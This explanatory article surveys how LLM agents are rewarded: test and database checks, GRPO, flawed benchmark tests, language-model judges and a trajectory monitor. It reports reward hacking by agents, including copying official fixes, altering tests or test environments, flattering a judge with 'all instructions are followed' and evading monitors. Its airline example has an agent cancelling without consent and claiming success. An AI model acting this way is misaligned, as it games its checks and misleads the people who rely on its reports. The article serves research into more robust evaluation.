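# Reward mechanisms for LLM agents: automated critics, ensembles of critics and human feedback

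## What a feedback system for an LLM agent consists of

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. These agents repair software, search the web and handle customer requests. Developers improve them largely by evaluating their attempts and feeding the evaluations back. The evaluator may be a program that runs tests, a second language model that reads the work, or a person. A feedback system consists of the agent, its practice tasks, the evaluators and the procedure that uses evaluations to change the agent's behaviour. Training strengthens whatever behaviour the evaluators accept, so the results depend heavily on them.

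*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, carries out its tool calls and keeps the loop running without a person at every turn. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on, such as a code repository, a browser or an airline's reservation database. In a survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) model the environment as a partially observable process, meaning that the agent never sees its true state directly. The agent receives only observations, such as a customer's message or a database reply, and chooses each action based on the history so far.

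A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its messages, tool calls, tool outputs and final result. This record can differ from the actual state of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" although the database may hold no reservation.

### A passenger who wants another flight

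For example, a passenger who bought a basic-economy ticket yesterday evening might ask an airline's service agent for a later flight on the same travel day. Company rules forbid changes to basic-economy tickets but allow a full cancellation within 24 hours of purchase. They also require the passenger's explicit consent before the agent alters anything. To handle the request correctly, the agent must look up the fare and time of purchase, explain that it cannot change the ticket, offer to cancel it and book a new one, quote the price, and edit the database only after the passenger says yes.

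Four aspects of this work, or facets, can each go right or wrong. The booking may be wrong because the agent picked the wrong flight. The agent may break the rules and still produce a perfect booking, because if it cancels before asking, the database ends up the same as after a correct attempt. The final message may be false, for instance if the agent promises a refund by tomorrow when the airline takes a week. And the agent may cause side effects, such as cancelling a travelling companion's ticket or issuing a voucher that nobody requested.

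The case resembles the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent works on a simulated company's database. Researchers divide such tasks along similar lines. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline attempt in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, passes only if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has told the customer what they needed to know. *VICT* (2026), which presents a method for tracing reward to individual tool calls, uses a finer division into database edits, confirmations, forbidden updates and checks on the final response. Even so, a message can contain every required fact and also make a false promise about the refund.

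### From the attempt to the weights

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the τ-bench airline tasks, using a setup that contains every part of a feedback system. Each task comes with a customer profile, instructions for the simulated customer, a reference list of correct tool calls and a target state for the database. The agent converses and calls tools for up to 40 turns. A program then compares the final database with the target and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

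That program is a critic, meaning any component that evaluates an agent's work, whether program or model. (Reinforcement learning also uses the word for a network that predicts future reward.) The number it returns is the reward, which the agent is trained to increase. In one of the tasks, the customer flatters the agent while asking it to cancel two reservations and modify a third. Before training, the model took 56 turns, called the cancellation function with the wrong reservation number and received a reward of 0. After training, it took 28 turns, made the right calls and received a reward of 1.

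A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy task even a clumsy attempt earns it. A widely used remedy is to let the model attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts with each other. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each attempt receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

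The optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of what the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lower it where the advantage is negative. Two measures keep the change small: a cap on how much a single update can gain from shifting those probabilities, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

If the agent makes eight attempts at the rebooking and the critic accepts two, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Accepted attempts get a larger advantage when they are rarer. A single accepted attempt among eight would get +2.65, while seven accepted attempts would get only +0.38 each. If the critic accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every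 advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal.

Suppose the agent cancelled before asking in one of the two accepted attempts. The database matched, so the critic returned 1. This attempt gets +1.73, the same as the correct one, because the formula uses only the reward and not what happened in the conversation. The optimiser therefore reinforces cancelling without consent as strongly as asking first. The critic's mistake also means that the optimiser reinforces the correct attempt less, since that attempt would have received +2.65 if the critic had rejected the other.

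### False passes, false fails and reward hacking

A critic makes a false pass when it accepts failed work and a false fail when it rejects successful work. According to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, false passes reinforce wrong behaviour during training and false fails penalise right behaviour. Suppose that, in the group of eight, both accepted attempts are correct but the critic has rejected a third correct one. That third attempt gets −0.58 when it should have had +1.29, so the optimiser pushes the agent away from a good solution.

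In an example from Anthropic's guide, the company's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer than the expected solution, but an airline might disagree. Whether the rejection was a false fail depends on whether the critic is supposed to represent the customer's intentions or the airline's.

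Other errors are less debatable. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set lists known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of its 50 tasks. The description of Princeton's cleaned version, which keeps the other 26, lists the kinds of fault, including answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights against the policy. Such a key wrongly fails an agent that follows the policy and passes one that breaks it. A database comparison is about as objective as a critic can be, but any mistake in the target carries over into the grade. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since added a broad set of community fixes to the tasks.

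Reward hacking means obtaining a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The Qwen Team treats it as a special case of the false pass and distinguishes it by its cause. An ordinary false pass comes from a gap in the critic, such as a test suite that covers too little. In reward hacking, the agent exploits an opening, as when a coding agent downloads the official fix from the internet and submits it as its own. Training can blur this distinction, because a shortcut that the agent first takes by accident earns the same positive advantage as real work, and after enough updates the agent may take it routinely.

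### One reward at the end, or one for each step

The database check gives an outcome reward, a single number for the whole attempt. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a reward of zero at every step except the last. Step rewards score each intermediate action, given what came before it.

Outcome rewards don't identify which actions caused the result. The plain group-relative update gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage. If an agent correctly looks up the reservation and checks the fare but then cancels the wrong ticket, all three actions get an advantage of −0.58. This partly evens out over many attempts, because correct lookups also occur in successful ones. But the signal is still coarse, and more so in longer conversations.

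Modecrua and colleagues found that a sensible-looking scheme of step rewards could make an agent perform worse. They gave 1.0 for a tool call that matched the reference list, 0.3 for any lookup that only read data and 0.1 for other calls that changed the database. The larger of their two models passed 58 per cent of the evaluation tasks before training, 54 per cent after training with these step rewards and 68 per cent after training with outcome rewards alone.

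Their explanation is that lookups were about equally common in successful and failed attempts (50.1 against 50.0 per cent), so rewarding them did not help the agent learn what leads to success. In failed attempts, the negative advantage from the outcome also outweighed the small bonus, and the optimiser suppressed lookups the agent needed. They then set the reward for lookups to zero, penalised database changes outside the reference list and reduced the weight of the outcome, and the model reached 69.5 per cent.

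Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70 per cent of the 14-point gap to a lower learning rate in the run with step rewards. The final improvement from 68 to 69.5 per cent amounts to only three of the 200 simulated conversations in the evaluation. A plain GRPO run that used outcome rewards for eight times as many training steps also ended at 54 per cent, so outcome rewards don't guarantee progress either. The experiment is good evidence that careless step rewards can steer training in the wrong direction, but much weaker evidence that careful ones work better than a single reward at the end.

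### What a critic's output is used for

So far the critic has supplied a training reward. It can also serve as a filter or as a source of written advice while the agent works, and its errors have different consequences in each role.

A critic can filter attempts by choosing which of several candidates the user gets. The model's weights don't change, and a wrong approval leads to one bad result. When the task is rebooking a real passenger, this only works on drafts or in a simulated copy of the database, because the agent can't rebook the same person several times to see which attempt turns out best.

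When a critic is used to filter training data, its verdicts determine which trajectories the developers keep as examples for the model to imitate. If the critic passes a bad trajectory, the model is trained on it. Rejecting a good one only wastes an example, whereas in group-relative training the same error would push the agent away from the right behaviour. The Qwen Team used an automated evaluator this way for long coding tasks and found that the data it selected gave better training results than a random sample under the same data budget.

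An agent can use written advice during an attempt. The survey of agentic reasoning by Liu and colleagues describes the basic loop, in which the model produces a draft, a critic (sometimes the same model under another prompt) points out errors, and the model revises with the critique in its context. A bare pass or fail doesn't identify the error, so the model can only retry. In the rebooking case, a critic that reads the conversation before the cancellation goes through could point out that the passenger has not agreed yet. A reward or filter applied after the attempt would come too late to save the ticket. Advice can also be wrong, and an agent that follows it may abandon a correct plan.

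A critic that does well in one role may do badly in another. The reward-model survey by Liu and colleagues reviews direct comparisons and concludes that critics which score single steps are often better than outcome critics at choosing among finished solutions to multi-step reasoning problems. Their advantage is less clear when their scores are used as training rewards, which can also lead to severe reward hacking. Much of this evidence comes from mathematics, where steps are easier to separate and check than in a conversation with a customer.

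### Scalability, faithfulness, robustness

The Qwen Team proposes three requirements for a feedback signal. Scalability means that the signal is cheap enough to produce at the volume training needs. Faithfulness is the share of the user's real intent that the signal reflects. Robustness means that its evaluations hold up on varied and adversarial inputs, and under the pressure of an agent that keeps getting better at earning reward. Most existing approaches, in the team's view, satisfy only two of the three:

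| Critic | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | yes | no, they cover a thin layer of intent | relatively |
| Language-model judges | yes | yes | no, a stronger agent can exploit them |
| Human experts | no | yes | yes |

The rebooking case fits this pattern. A database check needs almost no resources, and the wording of the final message cannot change its result, but it misses the lack of consent and the false promise about the refund. A language-model judge can catch both by reading the whole conversation, but a confident, well-phrased message may lead it to score the attempt too highly. An experienced supervisor would probably notice everything but could not review attempts fast enough. Modecrua and colleagues analysed 5,952 attempts from a single training run; at five minutes each, a reviewer would need almost 500 hours.

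The table is a rule of thumb, and no experiment has established it as a whole. The word "relatively" in the row for tests matters, because the Qwen Team's coding agents found ways around their tests until the team began monitoring the agents' trajectories. The "yes" for human robustness is also open to doubt. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so that human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. The Qwen Team also concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective while the agent improves, so developers must keep rebuilding their critics during training.

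## Tests and state checks as rewards

Most executable rewards for coding agents come from work programmers have already done. Users of the code-hosting site GitHub file bug reports and feature requests as issues. A programmer who resolves an issue submits a pull request, a set of edits that the project's maintainers review and merge. The pull request often includes new tests as well as the fix. Agent developers can restore the project to its state before the pull request, give the agent the issue and use the programmer's tests as the critic.

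### From a merged change to a reward

The coding tasks in *The Verification Horizon* come from a pipeline that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-Universe*. They started with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them down to about one million, discarding any without tests. A language model splits each remaining change into a fix patch, which alters the program, and a test patch, which alters the tests. The pipeline then restores the project to its state before the fix and applies only the test patch.

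Next, a building agent installs the project's dependencies and writes a script that runs the tests. The script's exit code determines the reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the same procedure works in any programming language. The pipeline accepts the script only if it fails on the old code and passes after the fix patch is applied. Otherwise, the building agent gets the result back and tries again. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6 to 94 per cent.

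A script can meet both conditions without running the code. For example, a script that searches the source file for a line from the official fix will pass any patch that contains the line, including one that doesn't work. Chen and colleagues therefore have a model read each script during the loop and reject those that never run the code. On 320 trial pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that distinguished the old version from the fixed one in 85.0 per cent of cases, and one that also passed this inspection in 77.8 per cent. The full run produced 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories.

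Benchmarks built this way usually have two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix, so they check the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions and check that the fix hasn't broken existing functionality. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and it earns the reward only if every test passes.

### Databases, files and devices

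When a task such as rebooking a flight produces no patch to test, a program can check the state the agent leaves behind. The designer sets the starting state, specifies the required end state and writes a query that checks for it after the attempt. The airline check described earlier does this with a database. If the task is to set a phone alarm for 7:00, the program could read the phone's stored alarms. If the task is to merge two spreadsheets, it could open the resulting file and compare the rows with the expected ones.

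Like a test, a state check should fail on the untouched starting state, since otherwise an agent that does nothing would earn the reward, and it should pass on a reference solution. It should also verify that the agent preserved everything else, as pass-to-pass tests do, because a query that only looks for the 7:00 alarm would accept an attempt that deleted every other alarm. Comparing the entire state with a target catches such side effects, but if the task has several good outcomes, using a single target will reject most of them.

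Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, avoid much of this problem in large software projects, where an agent has to extend its own code over 5 to 15 steps. With few exceptions, their checks use only the program's external interface, such as its command line, network protocol or file format, so the agent can organise its code in any way. To grade a database engine, for example, a check can send it queries and compare the answers with those of SQLite, an established engine. They also derive the instruction and the check from the same source, such as a published language specification, so that the two agree. Deriving both this way requires such a source, which many everyday requests lack.

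### Valid tests that make bad rewards

If a test fails before the fix and passes after it, at least one solution earns the reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that other correct solutions may still fail the test, and incorrect ones may pass. Programmers write such tests to check their own fix, often after discussions that are not recorded in the issue.

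Sometimes the instruction omits what the tests require. *The Verification Horizon* includes a task whose entire instruction is "do-while loop", although the tests also cover a bitwise operator. In another task, the requirements are in a private Slack channel that the agent can't open. In other tasks, the tests check the wrong thing. In one, a physics package fails to load when an optional component is missing, but the tests cover unrelated plasma calculations, so fixing the bug doesn't affect the reward. Another task's tests expect a message containing the original programmer's spelling mistake.

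Zhang and colleagues examined a training task based on an issue in the data-analysis library pandas. The issue calls for a warning but does not specify its text, while the hidden test requires the original programmer's exact wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, and four failed only because their wording differed. Training therefore favoured the original wording over others that resolved the issue equally well.

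Tests can also be too loose. In the same study, 26.1 per cent of 1,854 distinct patches that passed were wrong, and another 37.3 per cent were undetermined. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if two language models had labelled it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that both the old code and the official fix handled properly. This strict rule misses patches that break nothing but fix only part of the problem.

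### How many tasks have flawed tests

SWE-bench Verified is one of two well-known benchmarks that OpenAI audited in 2026. It consists of 500 tasks, which the company selected in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8 per cent they covered functions that the description did not mention, and 5.1 per cent had other faults. One set of tests imports a helper function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails.

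Because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with, 59.4 per cent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16 per cent. The audit did not cover 362 of the tasks, and some of those may be easy to pass because their tests are too loose.

OpenAI also found that strict tests can reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced the parameter.

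OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. In one review of the flagged tasks, agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI's estimate of about 30 per cent lies between the two, and is too low if the filter missed broken tasks among the 445 it did not flag.

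By then frontier models were passing up to 80.3 per cent of SWE-bench Pro. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through loose tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the fix.

Training sets get less scrutiny than benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks from GitHub. Models from two companies examined every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. When either model flagged an assertion as possibly too strict, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. An assertion counted as flawed only if it rejected a fix that the model rated as a reasonable reading of the issue. Of 2,001 tasks, 55 per cent had at least one such assertion. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a similar loss. Of 17,861 tasks that ran properly, only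 7,500 remained after filtering for agreement between the issue, the tests and the reference fix.

### A judge that screens the tasks

Engineers can't review hundreds of thousands of tasks by hand, so *The Verification Horizon* uses a language-model judge to screen them before training. The judge works inside the task's environment, where it can read files, run commands and inspect the tests. It decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match the instruction. The Qwen Team compared several versions of the judge against human labels, measuring precision (the share of judge-approved tasks that the annotators also approved) and recall (the share of annotator-approved tasks that the judge also approved).

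| Version of the judge | Instruction is clear: precision / recall (%) | Tests match instruction: precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 votes | 95.5 / 92.2 | 73.5 / 76.6 |
| Majority of 5 votes | 97.2 / 89.6 | 72.7 / 85.1 |
| 3 votes, with worked examples | 100 / 85.7 | 78.7 / 78.7 |
| 3 votes, with examples and the reference fix | 100 / 83.1 | 75.9 / 87.2 |

The judge recognises a clear instruction quite reliably but has much more trouble telling whether the tests match it, since it has to work out from the source code what the tests cover. Using five votes instead of three raised recall on this second question by 8.5 points and hardly changed precision. Showing the judge the reference fix had a similar effect.

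These gains rest on very few tasks. The percentages are consistent with a benchmark in which the annotators approved the tests of 47 tasks. If so, the reference fix raised the judge's correct approvals from 37 to 41 and its wrong ones from 10 to 13. With the fix, about a quarter of the tasks that the judge approved still had tests that the annotators considered mismatched.

The Qwen Team trained a version of Qwen-Turbo with and without this filter. With the filter, the training curves were higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified, but the team does not quantify the gains. It also noticed that low-quality tasks were most common among those the model never solved.

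That finding suggests a cheaper filter, which is simply to drop every task the model never solves. Zhang and colleagues tested this against their audit. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on sets of 512 tasks, repeated each run with three random seeds and measured the share of attempts that solved a task in two benchmarks outside the training data:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
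|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Tasks that the model never solved had the most flaws. In the original set, 74 per cent of them had a test that rejected correct fixes, against 20 per cent of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. But a task provides no training signal when every attempt at it fails. The flawed never-solved tasks made up 11.1 per cent of the groups of attempts in training but only 0.9 per cent of the groups that provided a signal. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5 per cent of the groups that provided a signal, and a filter on the pass rate keeps them. Dropping unsolved tasks therefore saves computing time but leaves in most of the errors that mislead the agent.

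The audited tasks led by a modest 2.4 and 2.7 points. Individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, and the study covers a single model. The judge and the audit also correct different errors to different degrees. When Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, scores on the two benchmarks did not change detectably. The benchmarks' own tests are also loose and would accept many of the same wrong patches, so this result doesn't show that loose tests are harmless.

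### How the agent reached the final state

Even a perfect test of the final state can't show whether the agent worked out a repair or copied it, just as the airline's database check can't show whether the passenger agreed before the cancellation. The problem affects evaluation as well as training. According to The Decoder, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

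Designers can remove some opportunities to game the checks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) restricts the agent's network access to the connection with its own model and regrades each patch in a clean container, so that changes outside the patch earn nothing. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own checks before release. One attack made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution, and they changed the check to block it.

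The Qwen Team had also hardened its environments before training. It removed later changes from the projects' histories and disabled network access for tasks that did not need it. *The Verification Horizon* then examines what Qwen-Turbo still did on the training tasks, where 59.99 per cent of all attempts passed:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Pass rate (%) | Difference from average (points) |
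|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11 | 56.55 | −3.44 |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.69 | 47.29 | −12.70 |
| Altering the test environment | 8.25 | 41.47 | −18.52 |
| Tailoring code to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 | −8.37 |
| Planning around how the grader works | 8.78 | 56.39 | −3.60 |
| Obtaining an existing solution | 4.32 | 72.34 | +12.35 |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.03 | 61.69 | +1.70 |

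The first five behaviours depend on something the environment leaves exposed, and attempts that included them passed less often than average. The team takes this as a sign that hardening had made these behaviours less effective. Another explanation is that agents turn to shortcuts mainly on tasks they can't solve, which would lower the pass rate even if the shortcuts helped. The categories are also broad. One example of altering tests is an agent that added a test file to reproduce a bug, as a careful programmer might.

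The clearest problem is agents obtaining an existing solution. Few attempts did this, but their pass rate was 12 points above average, so training would tend to reinforce the behavior. Across all attempts, the correlation between obtaining a solution and passing was weak, at 0.054, where 1 is a perfect association.

### The behaviour monitor

The Qwen Team responded by adding a second critic that evaluates the trajectory instead of the result. This behaviour monitor records the agent's commands, network access, file operations and final patch, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. A match reduces the reward. After each training interval, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new attempts and adds recurring shortcuts to the list.

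*The Verification Horizon* reports results on three versions of SWE-bench. A solution that passes the tests counts as hacked if it triggers the monitor and as clean if it doesn't. The last row below adds the two rates to give the pass rate from the tests alone.

| Average over three benchmarks (%) | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked solutions | 28.57 | 0.56 |
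| Clean solutions | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| All solutions that pass the tests | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The monitored agent scores almost eight points lower on the usual measure, the test pass rate. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the unmonitored agent, which took shortcuts in over a third of its attempts. During the unmonitored run, the test pass rate could stay high while the share of clean solutions fell sharply towards the end.

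However, the monitor assigns the "clean" and "hacked" labels, and the Qwen Team does not report how often it is wrong. The same kind of monitor also supplied the penalty in training, so the agent learned to satisfy the kind of critic that later graded it.

False alarms would make the unmonitored agent look worse than it was. For example, an agent might visit a project's website for ordinary documentation and still match a pattern. But the gain in clean solutions would disappear only if about 70 per cent of the solutions flagged as hacks in the unmonitored run were legitimate. That seems unlikely, so false alarms alone probably can't explain the improvement.

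A more serious possibility is that the monitor missed some shortcuts, because a shortcut that isn't on the list counts as clean. If about a third of the monitored agent's clean solutions relied on such shortcuts, and none of the unmonitored agent's did, the two agents would be equally good. Training also encourages this error, since an agent can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by taking shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. Agents in other experiments have learned to evade monitors in this way. Finding out how much of the 20-point gain is real would require people to label a random sample of attempts from both runs, including those that never triggered the monitor.

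## Language models as judges of an agent's work

Tests and state checks cover only what a program can look up. They can't determine whether a web page looks right, whether a reply follows all of a customer's instructions, or whether a research answer is based on pages the agent opened. Developers use a language model to judge such work. In the simplest case, the judge is an ordinary model prompted with the task, some evidence of what the agent did, and grading instructions.

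### What a judge sees and what it returns

The evidence a judge is given limits which mistakes it can catch. Suppose the airline agent cancels the passenger's ticket before asking, cancels a companion's ticket as well, and then reports that everything went smoothly. A judge that sees only the final message has little evidence of these mistakes. A judge that sees the whole trajectory can detect that the agent cancelled the ticket before the passenger agreed, and it may also notice the companion's ticket if it picks out one tool call among dozens. The database shows that the companion's ticket was cancelled, but not that the agent acted without consent.

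A judge can return a verdict, a score or a written critique. Unlike a verdict, a score can distinguish a failed attempt that came close to succeeding from one that didn't.

Some judges can also run code, query a database or click through a page to get evidence that the agent did not write.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. For the rebooking, it might have four criteria: a correct booking, consent before the cancellation, a true final message and no side effects. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge finds criterion $i$ met and 0 if not, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that criterion. The weighted-sum reward for a rubric with $d$ criteria is

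$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i}$$

and the all-or-nothing reward is

$$R_{\text{all}} = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_d$$

An attempt that meets every criterion except asking for consent first scores 0.75 if all four criteria have equal weight, 0.5 if consent counts three times as much as each of the others, and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule.

Partial credit rewards the agent for getting closer, but it also lets the agent collect most of the reward while always skipping the hardest criterion. The all-or-nothing rule prevents this, but with a long rubric the judge's mistakes produce many false fails and few false passes. If a judge is wrong about each of ten criteria 5 per cent of the time, independently, a response that meets all ten passes only about 60 per cent of the time, while one that misses a single criterion passes about 3 per cent of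 the time.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared such rewards by training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Their benchmark has 1,645 conversations, with prompts and rubrics written by experts, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion. The model scored 51.4 per cent before training, 58.1 per cent after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 per cent after training with an equally weighted sum. They left other weightings for future work. They report an average of 55.7 per cent for an even mix of the two rewards, but the three category scores they list for it average 52.8, so it is unclear whether the mix beat the weighted sum.

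The benchmark favours the all-or-nothing reward because it grades by the same rule. Results also differ widely between categories, which the averages don't show. On instructions carried over from earlier turns, the weighted sum scored 64.4 per cent, compared with 56.4 for the all-or-nothing reward. On single prompts with six or more instructions, the weighted sum scored 49.8 per cent, below the untrained model's 60.7.

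Experts can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so He and colleagues trained one copy of Maverick to write rubrics and another to judge responses against them. To create training data for the judge, human experts marked whether each response met each criterion and wrote down why. The judge first learned to reproduce these evaluations through supervised training on about 5,000 prompts. It then wrote its own justifications and verdicts on about 14,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for the share of criteria on which its verdicts matched the experts'.

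The researchers measured agreement with human labels on held-out data using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. Maverick scored 0.515 with a prompt alone, 0.656 after supervised training and 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which graded the benchmark, scored 0.723 without special training. Training improved the judge substantially, but it still makes many errors. The rubrics it applies during training are also imperfect, as the rubric writer's F1 score against expert rubrics was 0.790.

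The judge bases its verdict only on the conversation and the response. It can check a criterion such as "five to eight hikes, ordered by duration" from the text, but it can't verify a claim about the outside world, such as a confirmed booking. A response can also mislead the judge about its own quality. Early in training, the model began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge rewarded them. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and similar clutter and one against responses that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments, though they support this with examples rather than a measured rate.

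### A judge trained to explain its score

An agent that searches the web and runs code leaves a record, or trajectory, that a judge can examine for bad working habits. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Agent-RRM to do this without access to the correct answer. Agent-RRM writes a reasoning trace that analyses the agent's logic and tool use. It also writes a short critique, which lists the faults for the agent to read and must not give away the answer, and scores the quality of the whole attempt between 0 and 1.

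To make training data, the researchers collected trajectories from several models of different sizes and had GPT-OSS-120B write all three parts of each evaluation. They instructed it to look for missing or pointless tool calls, unverified guesses and invented tool results. They first trained Agent-RRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate 28,000 of these evaluations, then used reinforcement learning on another 90,000 examples to refine its reasoning and scores. No person labelled the data, so the smaller judge could inherit any blind spots of GPT-OSS-120B.

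Fan and colleagues used the judge in three ways, all with an agent based on Qwen3-8B. Reagent-C leaves the agent's weights alone. The agent makes an attempt, reads the critique and tries again. Reagent-R uses the score $s$ in training, where it supplements a check of the final answer:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,s$$

Reagent-U uses both outputs in training. The agent makes a group of attempts and revises each one after a critique. The optimiser then compares the first and revised attempts in a single pool. After training, the agent works without critiques.

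The table shows the share of questions each version answered correctly on three benchmarks that require web searches or other tools.

| Version of the agent | GAIA, text questions (%) | WebWalkerQA (%) | xbench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 |
| Reagent-C (critique, no training) | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 |
| Trained on the answer check alone | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
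| Reagent-R (answer check and score) | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 |
| Reagent-U (answer check, score and critique) | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from ordinary training with the answer check. On GAIA, which has 103 text questions, adding the score produced three more correct answers, and adding the critique as well produced ten. Reagent-U may also have trained on more attempts. If its groups start with eight attempts like the others, the revisions bring the total to 16 per question.

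The score is useful because it distinguishes between attempts when the answer check doesn't. Even if all eight answers are wrong, the agent can learn that a careful search is better than a guess. But when $R_{\text{answer}}$ is the same for the whole group, the judge has more influence than the factor of 0.3 suggests, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.3 and the judge's scores alone determine the advantages. A poor judge therefore does the most harm on these questions.

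In one case from the study, the agent had to identify the American nuclear test with the same yield as a catastrophe described in Encyclopaedia Britannica. It searched, saw several estimates of the Tunguska explosion's yield, assumed 5 megatons and answered "Cannikin". The judge's critique pointed out that the agent had never opened the Britannica page. On the second attempt, the agent opened it, found 15 megatons and gave the correct answer, "Bravo".

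In the other question, four painters work three-eighths of every day for three weeks, and the agent has to find how many hours each one worked. It divided the total by four and got 47.25 hours instead of 189. The critique didn't mention this error, and its only objection was that the agent's first piece of code lacked a print statement. A judge can see from the record that a step is missing, but to find a wrong step it has to solve the problem correctly itself. The agent still got the right answer on its second attempt, without useful advice, so part of Reagent-C's gain may come from simply trying twice.

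### Using a web page instead of reading it

*The Verification Horizon* describes a judge for web pages that can interact with the pages it assesses. The Qwen Team developed it after finding the limits of a static judge, which receives screenshots and source code and rates each item on a checklist from 0 to 10. The checklists average 25.9 items and cover function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. In a trial with 671 tasks, the static judge ranked eight models much as people did, but it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual comparisons. This low agreement matters because training depends on comparisons between individual attempts.

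Screenshots capture only a few states of a page, so they rarely show what happens when a visitor submits a form or opens a menu. According to the static judge's prompt, dynamic behaviour can be checked only in the code. If the checklist includes a working menu, the judge must rely mainly on code that appears to implement one, and additional code can make the implementation look more complete. In training against static judges, the model wrote longer and longer styling and scripts, which raised its scores.

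The interactive judge works in three stages. A planning model receives the task, the checklist and a description of the page's elements, and writes a full list of actions, such as clicks, scrolling, key presses and form entries. A program carries them out in a real browser and records the screen, changes to the page and error messages. A judge model then scores the source code and frames from the recording against the checklist.

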